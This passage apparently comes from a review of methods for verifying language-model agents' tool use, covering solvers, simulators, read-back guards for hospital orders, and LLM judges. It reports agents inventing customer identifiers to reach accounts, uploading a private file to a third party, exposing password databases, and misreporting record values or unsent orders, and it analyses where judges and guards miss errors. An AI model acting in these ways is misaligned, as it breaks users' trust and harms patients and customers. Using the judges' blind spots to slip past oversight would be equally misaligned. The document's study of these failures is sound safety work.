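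A solver can also show that a repair has failed. In 39 scenarios with faults such as overloaded lines, an agent built on GPT-4o proposed a change, reran the power flow and tried again if any limits were still violated. It fully repaired 17 of them, while a model that proposed a single change without a solver repaired three. The comparison favours the agent because it had up to 50 rounds. The operator would know which 22 scenarios the agent left unrepaired, because the solver counts the remaining violations regardless of what the agent claims.

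*VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested how well models turn a question into a solver run and read the result. It used 150 four-option multiple-choice questions about a small local grid, with answers computed by VeraGrid, an open-source solver. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 41.3% to 49.3% correctly without tools. When they could write the solver's input file, run it and read the output, they answered 97.3% to 100% correctly. Access to the solver mattered far more than the choice of model. Opus 4.8, for example, rose from the lowest score without the solver, 41.3%, to 98.7% with it.

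With the solver, the seven models made only eight errors in 1,050 answers. One error occurred because the model never ran the solver. In the other seven errors, the solver ran properly but the model misused its output, for example by computing a line's losses from one end only. All the questions concerned one eight-bus grid, and the prompt described it, so the models had little chance to describe the wrong grid. The same solver produced the answer key, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the solver.

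An agent can also reach a right answer through poor work. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) therefore includes a hidden evaluator that recomputes the physics behind an agent's report. In a pilot that included four language-model agents, the agents differed in whether they found the most dangerous line failures, whether they submitted a report at all, and whether they backed it with evidence.

### The right answer to the wrong question

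A solver works from the inputs it receives, even if they are wrong. The charging scheduler divides the day into 96 quarter-hours, so a car that arrives at 6 pm arrives in slot 72. If the model writes 18 instead, the solver returns the best schedule for a car that arrives at 4:30 am. That schedule obeys every limit, the model's report matches it, and rerunning the solver gives the same result. Rojas and colleagues saw no such mistake in their 20 days, but the checks on the output would not have caught one.

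Mistakes of this kind are more common when the model has to write the whole problem. In optimization modelling, the model turns a description of, say, a factory's orders and machines into an objective and a set of constraints, and a solver finds the best plan. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, where the code fails or the solver finds no feasible plan, from semantic errors, where the code returns an answer to a different problem. Semantic errors were more common on a benchmark of industrial problems. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, the model had corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones, which produce no error message to show that something is wrong.

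Output that runs can still be wrong in most cases. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote problems that the solver could solve 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of them were the intended problem. This was a hard test because its scenarios combined several parts. Stronger models make a different mix of mistakes. In *FrontierOR* (2026), wrong or missing constraints were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its errors, while Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more errors in the code itself.

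The effect of a wrong constraint depends on whether it is too loose or too strict. If the model leaves out the charging site's 50 kW limit, the solver may choose a schedule that overloads the site. If the model adds a limit that doesn't exist, the schedule is safe but may be worse than necessary, or the solver may find no solution, as *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains.

One way to look for missing constraints is to change the data and see whether the answer changes. If a much smaller site limit leaves the best schedule unchanged, the limit is probably missing from the problem. ReLoop, a system built on this idea, raised the share of correct problems from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus. The method only works if the tester knows which number in the program is the site limit, so ReLoop asks a language model to find it. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization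 Models* (2026) proposes listing every quantity and its value before modelling starts, and checking that each value appears in the original description.

Perturbation tests still miss many errors. *ORSMT* (2026) compares the meaning of formulations more directly and identified 1,905 wrong ones. Many of these allowed decisions that the real problem forbids, and ReLoop passed 1,090 of the 1,109 such cases it judged. Passing a perturbation test is therefore weak evidence that a formulation matches the real problem.

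The same limit applies to medicine. A dose calculator that receives another patient's lab result will compute the right dose for the wrong patient.

### Flying the mission in a simulator first

Some actions are too costly to try for real but follow physics that software can imitate. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, apply this to drones. A language model writes a program for a mission such as delivering parcels or surveying a farm. AeroEval then puts the program through two stages:

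1. It checks the code for syntax errors, for calls to functions that the drone doesn't have, and for missing parts of the mission. A language model does the last of these checks and part of the second.
2. It flies the program in a physics simulator and compares the flight with the mission's requirements, such as avoiding buildings and covering the whole field.

If either stage fails, AeroEval returns a description of the fault, and the model writes a new program.

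Of 293 programs written for five kinds of mission, 151 passed the code checks, and 103 of those then failed in the simulator or on their simulated flight. When Astu and colleagues used only the code checks, delivery flights went straight into a building in 8 of 10 runs. Such programs have no syntax errors, and the fault appears only when the flight path meets the building.

The two stages also worked better together. With up to three rewrites, 44% of runs succeeded with the code checks alone, 56% with the flight checks alone and 88% with both. On 20 navigation tasks, an existing system that used simulator feedback completed 11 on its own and 19 with AeroEval added. On the more complicated missions, success rose from 17 to 44 of 50 runs, but the baseline had one attempt at each and AeroEval had up to 15.

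The navigation result is firmer because a program compared each flight with a reference path. The complicated missions have many acceptable paths, so a language model judged them from a list of coordinates and a written description of the obstacles. When Astu and colleagues compared these judgements with an expert's, the model had accepted 3 of 12 flights that the expert rejected. They count a run as successful if AeroEval accepts it, so the 44 successes may include some bad missions. Ordinary code could check more reliably whether a path crosses a building, since that is a matter of geometry.

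A simulator also has to resemble the place where the drone will fly. Three accepted programs flew successfully on a small real drone, but only once each, in an open field, and after an expert had reviewed them. Astu and colleagues rightly claim no formal guarantee. The process can also be slow. An accepted program for inspecting radio towers took about 2.4 hours to produce, including the simulated flights. A hospital could test an order in a copy of its record system, which would show whether the software accepts the order but not how the patient's heart will respond.

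### When the reply never comes

The simplest check after a write is to read the record back. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) stresses that this check should use a different code path from the one that did the work. If a program reports "saved" because it reached the end of its instructions, requesting its status again provides no new evidence, but a fresh database query might show that the record never changed.

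Reading back matters most when the reply to a write gets lost. Suppose the model sends the correct order for 30 mEq of potassium and the connection times out. The server may have saved the order before the connection failed, or the order may never have arrived. The model gets the same error message in both cases.

| What happened to the first order | The model sends it again | The model gives up |
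|---|---|---|
| The server saved it | Two orders, 60 mEq in total | One order, as intended |
| It never arrived | One order, as intended | No order |

No fixed policy is right in both rows. The agent has to find out which row it is in, and it can do so by comparing the record before and after the write. MedGuard, a layer between the model and its tools that Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built for health records, works as follows:

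1. Before sending the order, it looks up the patient's existing orders that match the new one, and notes their identifiers.
2. It sends the order. If the server's reply is clear, nothing more is needed.
3. If the reply is lost or ambiguous, it repeats the lookup.
4. If exactly one new matching order has appeared, it treats the write as successful and doesn't resend. If none has appeared, it resends once. If several have appeared, or the lookup fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

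The first lookup is essential because the patient may already have an order for 30 mEq from the day before. If the software only checked after the timeout, it would find that order and could mistake it for the new one.

A server can also prevent duplicates if each order carries an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the sender repeats a request. The server executes the first request with a given key and ignores later copies. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines such keys with a read-back step. If its checker returns "unknown", as it also can, the software waits and checks again before deciding whether to resend.

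They tested this on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs per setting. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, success rose from 64% to 100%, and the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20%. On the other task, recording an invoice, both versions nearly always succeeded, but duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. An operator who checked only the success rate on the invoice task would have missed almost all of the duplication problem.

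These gains probably overstate the benefit to a sensible developer, because the baseline prompt told the agent to retry without checking. It is also unclear why a fifth of the protected runs still produced duplicates when every request carried a key. A separate test on the customer task suggests that resending needs care. An agent that checked the record but never resent succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one that checked and then resent if necessary, and 58% for one that retried without checking. The first two figures are too close to rank, but there is no sign that resending helped.

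### Six faults in a hospital record

Zhan and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, uses the same kinds of task as MedAgentBench, but it saves the agent's orders and deliberately introduces faults. The table lists the six classes of fault, MedGuard's response to each, and the number of trials per model.

| Fault | What goes wrong | MedGuard's response | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
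| Interface drift | The server rejects a search term because its name has changed | Look up the current name and repair the request | 152 |
| Transient failure | The server briefly returns an error | Retry the read a limited number of times | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The reply contains an out-of-date lab result | Read the authoritative record, including later pages | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | The reply contains another patient's records | Check the patient's identity and read again | 104 |
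| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | Keep only finalised results | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | A write times out, having been saved in half the trials | Compare the record before and after | 120 |

A trial counts as a safe success only if the answer is correct, the record contains every required change, and the agent made no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order or a write to the wrong patient. MedGuard can access only information the agent could have looked up, not the benchmark's answers.

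Zhan and colleagues tested eight open-weight models in nine configurations, running one model both with and without extended reasoning. On tasks that a configuration could solve without faults, unguarded agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the trials with faults. The last column below gives the gain from MedGuard on those tasks, in percentage points, with its 95% interval. The other columns cover all tasks, so subtracting them does not give this gain.

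| Model | No faults, unguarded | Faults, unguarded | Faults, guarded | Gain on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 (42.0 to 51.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 (35.2 to 54.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 (36.4 to 46.8) |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 (23.2 to 42.0) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 (18.7 to 25.0) |
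| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 (16.4 to 24.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 (6.6 to 33.3) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 (9.6 to 21.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 (6.1 to 21.2) |

The guard restored nearly all the performance that Qwen3-8B with reasoning had lost to the faults. It made little difference for Llama, because Llama could do only 34 of the 255 tasks to begin with.

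In the 60 trials where the server had saved the order before the timeout, no guarded model created a duplicate. Without the guard, Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with an ordinary retry rule and five without one, so retrying automatically was far more dangerous than leaving the decision to the model. Llama and Phi created no duplicates even without the guard, but they did poorly on the tasks overall.

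The same researchers designed both the faults and the guard, and the guard has a remedy for every class of fault in the test. The gains therefore show that the remedies work on the faults they were made for. The test does not measure how often those faults occur in a real hospital, or how well the guard handles faults that nobody anticipated.

### Written advice against a guard

The unguarded agents had not been told to check patients' identities or read an order back after a timeout. Zhan and colleagues tested whether such instructions would help, in one of the few direct comparisons between prompting and verification on the same tasks. They gave one group of agents a written checklist for verifying identity, evidence and the outcome of writes, along with access to all the interfaces the guard could use. Another group automatically received the raw evidence, such as the matching orders before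 and after a write, but had to interpret it themselves. The table gives safe success in the trials with faults.

| Model | No help | Checklist | Evidence supplied | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

With each task weighted equally, agents with the checklist trailed the guard by 14.3, 18.9 and 17.5 points for three models. For the fourth, Llama, the difference could have been due to chance. The checklist helped Ministral considerably and the other two not at all. Supplying the evidence helped little more, which suggests that the models struggled to act correctly on what they read as well as to remember to look.

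When every agent was limited to 12 calls, including the guard's own, guarded agents still beat unguarded ones by 14 to 21 points for the same three models, so the guard's advantage did not come simply from making more calls. Removing the checks on reads lowered performance by 7 to 16 points and removing the before-and-after comparison lowered it by 5 to 7, so both contributed. The guarded agents also used 18% to 37% fewer tokens, presumably because they spent less effort recovering from bad replies.

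The largest of these models has 20 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to frontier models, which might follow the checklist much better. On 100 questions about real, de-identified hospital records, where the agents only had to read, the guard also had no clear advantage over the checklist for any model tested. Across 500 trials, GPT-OSS answered 133 correctly without help, 175 with the checklist and 187 with the guard.

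### Where the guard failed or did harm

A higher rate of safe success did not always mean fewer unsafe records. In 202 trials per model that required a write, the number that left or produced a forbidden change fell from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5, from 73 to 48 for Ministral and from 67 to 5 for Gemma. But it rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi, and also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. MedGuard checks whether a write took effect but does not check whether the order was right. One likely reason for the increases is that an agent stopped by a fault writes nothing, while an agent that recovers can go on to write the wrong thing.

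Ministral's results show how an average can hide this. On extra tasks with altered conditions, the guard raised its safe success by 23 points, but unsafe outcomes in the trials that required a write rose from 172 to 307 of 504. The gain did not come from placing required orders more reliably. A hospital that looked only at the overall score could have installed a guard that made this model's required orders less safe.

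The before-and-after comparison also assumes that a saved order is visible at once and that nobody else places a matching order in the meantime. Many real databases break the first assumption, because a read can reach a copy that has not yet received the latest write. When Zhan and colleagues hid a saved order from the next lookup, all four guarded models they tested failed all 60 trials, because MedGuard's rule is to resend any order that the lookup doesn't return.

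In trials that broke the second assumption, another program placed a matching order. GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 such trials with the guard, up from 3 without it. In a hospital, if a nurse's order appeared after the timeout, the guard could misidentify it as the model's and treat the model's order as having gone through.

Some of the recovery from brief server errors was also easier than it looked, because the guard makes some reads before the agent's call, and these could use up the injected error. When Zhan and colleagues timed the error to hit the agent's own call, GPT-OSS did 2.8 points worse with the guard than without it.

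The guard's worst result was with Qwen3.5, on tasks in which agents had to act on records from an outside source. Successes fell from 481 to 297, a loss of 25 points when each task counts equally. Even with no faults, they fell from 125 to 69 of 138. Unsafe outcomes fell from 12 to none, so reporting only that figure would have made the guard look successful. On the same tasks, GPT-OSS's successes rose from 519 to 726 of 732, and its unsafe outcomes fell from 62 to none.

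Zhan and colleagues traced this loss to the guard's error messages. When Qwen3.5 wrote an invalid search, the server returned a detailed error, but the guard replaced it with a general message that verification had failed. The model repeated the invalid search and never placed the order. In Caldeira's bank-transfer example, an error naming the missing field was enough for the agent to correct its call. A guard that passes on the server's message might avoid the problem, though Zhan and colleagues did not test one.

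A hospital that controls its ordering server would do better to handle lost replies with idempotency keys, because the server tracks which requests it has executed even when a lookup does not yet show the result. A hospital that can't change its server could have the guard wait and look again before resending, and pass the case to a pharmacist if the outcome is still unclear. These measures don't correct a wrong dose. If the model mistakenly orders 300 mEq and the server saves it, the record will still match what the model sent.

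## Using a second model as the checker

A second language model can check a proposed tool call against the wording of the request. A conventional program can recompute a potassium dose, but it cannot detect that the clinician only wanted a repeat blood test, because that intent is expressed only in the request's text. Developers call a model in this role a judge or a verifier. It receives the request, the proposed call and any other material the developer supplies, such as a policy or the patient's lab results, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason.

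A judge can also detect faults that no one wrote a rule for. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a receipt to a PDF and uploaded it to an outside website, which completed the task but gave a private document to a third party. A judge can check any task for actions the user would object to, whereas a developer who wanted to forbid them in code would have to foresee them for each task.

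The main objection is that a judge is another language model and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose the first model would get 10 of 100 orders wrong, and so would the judge. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about one order. But if both misread the same abbreviation in a doctor's note, they could be wrong on the same ten orders, and the judge would approve all ten. The judge also reads the first model's text, so a fluent explanation may lead it to approve a wrong order.

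### How to tell whether a judge works

Developers often test a judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's. In *ToolLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen-Max to screen synthetic tool calls for training data. They labelled a random sample of 100 themselves, and the judge agreed with them on 94. They fairly call this a sanity check, since with 100 samples the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 97%. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms. If 94 of the samples had been valid, a judge that approved everything would also have scored 94%.

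The judge made some surprisingly simple mistakes. It sometimes passed a call with a fractional number where the schema required an integer, an error that any schema check would catch. It also accepted the name of a geographic location where the tool needed a city, which is much harder to catch with code.

Ghafouri used a more informative test, called paired discrimination. It starts with a correct run of a task. Ghafouri copied the run, inserted one error, and showed the two versions to a judge separately. If the judge flags only the faulty version in $b_{10}$ of $n$ pairs, and only the correct version in $b_{01}$ pairs, its score is

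$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}.$$

A judge's discrimination is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of correct runs it flags. If a judge flags 80 of 100 faulty runs but also 50 of 100 correct ones, its discrimination is only 0.30. A judge that flags every run catches every error but scores zero, because it also flags every correct run.

### 416 faulty clinical runs

Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks, 137 produced by agents and the rest by scripts. Altering copies of these runs gave 416 faulty runs, each containing one error from eight possible types. Another 60 copies contained harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges were not simply reacting to any change. Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, then assessed every run under eight combinations of evidence and instructions.

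The table shows the judges' results as they saw more of each run. The judges were told to give an overall assessment in the first row and to check each step in the others. Rewording the instruction in this way changed discrimination by at most 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
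|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.01 | 56% |
| Tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judge models that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When an error leaves the answer unchanged, the two runs look identical to such a judge, so no model could have done better. The judges flagged about 55% of those faulty runs, but they flagged correct runs just as often. Reporting only the 55% figure would wrongly suggest that they detected more than half of the errors.

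Showing the judges the record system's responses raised their discrimination by 0.39 across all errors, and by 0.64 for errors in which the agent misreported a value from the record. Without those responses, a judge that sees an order for 300 mEq has little to compare it with, because it can't see that the lab result was 3.2.

Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help, and it lowered their discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. One plausible explanation is that the judges partly trusted the agent's account of what the record contained. Chen and colleagues remove an agent's reasoning before their judge reads the run, because the agent's claims about its own safety may be false.

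### Judges and rules together

Ghafouri also ran a rule-based checker on the same faulty runs. It could read the full patient record but not the benchmark's reference answers. The table shows how often the checker, the average judge and a majority of the six judges caught each type of error. The judges here saw the whole run, including the agent's reasoning.

| Inserted error | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
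|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Lab check skipped | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The checker and the judges had different weaknesses. The checker missed every wrong code because its rules did not cover them, while a majority of judges caught all 60. The judges were worse at detecting when an agent had ignored a lab result or never sent an order, but the checker caught all of those cases. Together they caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so that both missed must all have been misreported values, because either the checker or the majority caught every error of the other types.

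The 97% figure measures only the share of errors caught, not the number of false alarms. An operator who stops every run that either check flags also gets the false alarms from both. The checker could not raise a false alarm on the correct runs in this study because Ghafouri had chosen only runs that the checker passed. The figure also depends on the mix of errors, and a hospital whose agent mostly misreported values would catch a much smaller share of its errors.

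The judges' failure to catch misreported values is strange, because they were given both numbers. Ghafouri reviewed 40 runs that judges had rated safe, and in nine of them the judge's own explanation mentioned the contradiction with the record. Clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe might fix this, although a checklist covering clinical evidence and medication details improved the scores only slightly.

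Medical training did not make a better judge either. MedGemma, a medically trained version of the general model Gemma 3, scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 at the same size. It also approved four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge approved any. Nine cases are too few to show that medical models are generally worse judges, but a hospital should not choose a judge just because it was trained on medical data.

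Combining all six judges raised discrimination only modestly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85. If each judge had caught 84% of errors independently, a majority vote would have caught at least 94%, but the actual vote caught 87%. Although the judges come from three model families, they tended to miss the same errors, which broadly fits the objection. After accounting for error types, however, Ghafouri found no sign that judges favoured agents from their own family.

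### When most calls are correct

In Ghafouri's test, faulty runs outnumbered correct ones. In a working hospital most calls should be correct, and this changes how much a flag is worth. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 calls, of which 1% are faulty. Approximate rates from the study, for judges that saw the record system's responses but not the agent's reasoning, are 88% detection and 7% false alarms. (The 88% applies to errors that leave the final answer unchanged. For the others it would be about 75%.)

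- Of the 10 faulty calls, the judge flags about 9.
- Of the 990 correct calls, it flags about 69.

So 78 calls get a flag, and only about one flag in nine is right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of calls is faulty, the judge detects a share $s$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of correct calls, then the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Faulty calls per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
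|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 69 | 11% |
| 50 | 44 | 67 | 40% |
| 250 | 220 | 53 | 81% |

As the agent improves, the judge's flags go from very reliable to unreliable, even though the judge has not changed. The last row is plausible, since a quarter of the agents' runs in Ghafouri's study broke at least one rule.

Ghafouri makes the same calculation for the strongest judge and finds that 25% of its warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. A more cautious judge, gpt-oss 20B, flagged only 1% of correct runs, so roughly 40% of its warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, but it missed 29% of the errors.

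How a hospital should use these flags depends on the harm a false one would do. If a flag automatically blocks the order, 69 patients in the example wait for a drug they need. If the flag goes to a pharmacist instead, the pharmacist reads 78 orders rather than 1,000, and the judge misses only about one faulty order. That seems worthwhile for a dangerous drug, provided the pharmacist keeps reading carefully after a long run of false alarms. A rule that recomputes the dose should still run first, because it can decide the clear cases without the judge's false alarms.

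### The verifier tax

The calculation leaves out what the agent does after a rejection. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran the τ-bench study behind the verifier tax that Dantas and colleagues describe. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and shop tasks, in three versions:

1. In the baseline, the model proposed tool calls and the software executed them directly.
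2. In the second version, the model first wrote a plan, then proposed a call, and then reviewed its own proposal as a verifier.
3. The third version was the same, except that the verifier's prompt also contained the company's safety rules.

They ran each task three times in each version, for a total of 2,970 runs, of which 990 had no verifier. The same model served as planner, actor and verifier throughout. It could revise a rejected proposal, but if the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the software accepted the third.

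A run counted as a safe success if the final database was correct and an audit found no violation, such as acting without the customer's confirmation or using an invented identifier. The table compares the first and third versions.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules | Tokens compared with no verifier |
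|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

As Dantas and colleagues reported, the verifier caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The table shows that safe success was just as rare without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low scores. It may have helped GLM-4-9B slightly on airline tasks.

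To achieve this, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as in the baseline. The 5% of GLM-4-9B's airline runs that used the most tokens each took about 335,000 or more, compared with a baseline average of 58,000. The baseline had neither a planner nor a verifier, and part of the increase comes from the planner, so adding only a verifier would use fewer tokens.

Recovery after a block was poor too. Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in about 21% of airline runs in which the verifier had intervened, and in nearly none of the shop runs after a safety rejection, though the shop figure rests on three cases. But agents this weak failed most tasks anyway. Runs with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no tool error. Success fell sharply, to 7.7%, only when a run had both. The tasks in these groups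 may have differed in difficulty, but a rejection by itself does not seem to have caused many failures.

The rule about accepting a third rejected proposal mattered little. It applied in 28 runs, only one of which succeeded. In those runs the verifier rejected each proposal for the same reason and the actor did not resolve the objection, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

### Why safe success was so low

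The most common violation in the shop by far was inventing an identifier, which Sah and colleagues found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs. In one baseline run, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the software gave it access to an account.

The verifier was unlikely to stop this. Its published prompt instructs it to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, because the agent needs such tools to identify anyone, and an agent that invents a name does so in this kind of call. The 94% interception rate also comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, so it is very unlikely to include these identifiers. The paper inconsistently describes that rate as both a share of forbidden actions and a share of runs.

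The audit may also have been too strict. It forbids identifiers that the agent did not retrieve from the system. The paper's main example of a safe recovery is an airline run in which GPT-OSS-20B, with the rule-aware verifier, correctly refused a refund. Yet the results list no safe successes on the airline tasks for that setup. In the example, the agent used a reservation number that the customer had typed. If the audit counts such a number as invented because no tool had returned it, many of the "unsafe" successes were harmless.

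Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the judge for this job with code that rejects any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session. This is a sensible use of a rule, as long as the code also accepts identifiers the customer has supplied.

### Other ways to use a judge

The verifier tax may therefore be largely due to this particular design and to weak agents. Reddy and colleagues found that rules written as code raised success on similar airline tasks, but they tested different models and did not use a judge. Chen and colleagues provide the closest contrasting case that uses a language model as the checker, though their agents operate a computer through its screen.

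The judge first reads the task and the agent's actions, without using any tools, and writes a list of what to check, such as whether the agent uploaded a private file. It then inspects the computer after the run by opening files, reading settings and looking at screenshots. In one case, screenshots could not show which files a command had changed, but the judge found that the agent had made hidden password databases readable by every user of the machine.

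Detection improved when the judge wrote the list and investigated in separate stages. Chen and colleagues measured detection with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe runs caught with the share of flags that were right. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, the full system scored 75.4, compared with 53.1 when the same model did both stages in a single prompt. In the single prompt, the model used about 200 tokens of reasoning to write the list, compared with about 1,600 when it had no tools. Access to the evidence was not enough if the judge had not worked out what to look for. Two other systems whose judges had tools but no separate list scored between 29 and 42, below the 69.1 scored by a judge that only looked at all the screenshots.

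They then used the judge to improve the agents. When the judge found a run unsafe, the software restored the computer to its starting state, added the judge's explanation to the agent's instructions and let the agent try again. The share of runs that ended up unsafe fell from 30.2% to 17.2%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In a preliminary test where the judge instead checked every action beforehand and blocked those it found unsafe, 19.8% of runs ended up unsafe.

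In the retry experiment, the agent and the judge were again the same model, Qwen3.6-35B, so a judge can be useful even when it shares the agent's model. However, an automated evaluator still rated more than one run in six as unsafe. Retries also require a computer that the developer can restore, so a hospital could use them in a test copy of its records but not after a patient has taken a drug. Blocking individual actions requires no reset, so the 19.8% figure is more relevant to a potassium order, though it is less certain.

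ToolLoop also suggests that a model can act on a rejection. At each stage of writing a training example, Zeng and colleagues sent rejected drafts back to the writer with a specific fault to fix. Among the examples they kept, the writer repaired a rejected draft within three tries 3,066 times. They discarded only 280 examples that it could not repair. Rewriting a made-up request is far easier than finding a permitted way to help a real customer, and the repaired drafts only had to satisfy the same checks. Still, the result suggests that using a judge does not always lead to the low recovery seen in τ-bench.

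### Giving a judge guidelines and a calibrated score

Two of the weaknesses above are that a judge may lack expertise and that its confidence means little. Ghafouri found that many judges reported high confidence in runs they called safe, even though the prompt had asked for the probability that the run was unsafe. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, try to address both problems. Their system, GLEAN, checks an agent that diagnoses patients with abdominal pain by requesting examinations and tests one at a time. It works as follows:

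1. It finds published clinical guidelines that match the agent's final diagnosis.
2. For each step the agent took, a judge answers yes or no to whether the step fits a guideline. The system records $s_t$, the probability that the judge gives to "yes".
3. It converts these probabilities to log-odds and adds them up, with less weight on early steps:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta^{\,T-t} \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

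4. It turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right, using a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes.

Suppose the judge gives 0.8 to the patient's history, 0.4 to the physical examination and 0.9 to a scan. The log-odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the total is 2.34. The poor fit of the examination lowers the score, but the scan outweighs it. The last step determines whether a total of 2.34 means, say, 80% or 95%.

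When the result is uncertain, the system looks for more evidence by adding another guideline and checking how well the same steps fit the guidelines for competing diagnoses. If the steps fit gallbladder disease as well as they fit pancreatitis, the score for pancreatitis falls.

The table shows how each part contributed when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was both agent and judge. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of diagnoses that were right.

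| Version of the judge | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the diagnosis is right | 0.650 | 0.372 |
| Also sees the agent's steps | 0.694 | 0.366 |
| Also has a guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 |
| Also adds up the evidence step by step | 0.855 | 0.223 |
| Also calibrated on 100 runs | 0.857 | 0.036 |

Using three guidelines raised the AUROC to 0.914, and the extra checks on uncertain cases raised it to 0.947. The otherwise complete system scored 0.632 with an empty page in place of the guideline text and 0.757 with a short abstract. A model that other researchers had trained to check medical reasoning did worse than GLEAN on every disease, which fits Ghafouri's finding about MedGemma. In both studies, the material a judge was given mattered more than its medical training.

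The calibration step hardly changed the ranking of the runs, but it made the probabilities more accurate, so that diagnoses with a score of 80% were right about 80% of the time. A hospital needs accurate probabilities if it wants to send every case below some level of confidence to a doctor.

That meaning holds only for the test's mix of cases, where half of the diagnoses were wrong. If the system gives an order a 10% chance of being right, that is a strong warning on the test's mix. But if 99% of orders were right before checking, the same evidence would leave the order about 92% likely to be right, because the starting odds are 99 times higher. A hospital would have to recalibrate the score on its own cases. It would need enough known errors to do this, and they are hard to collect when errors are rare.

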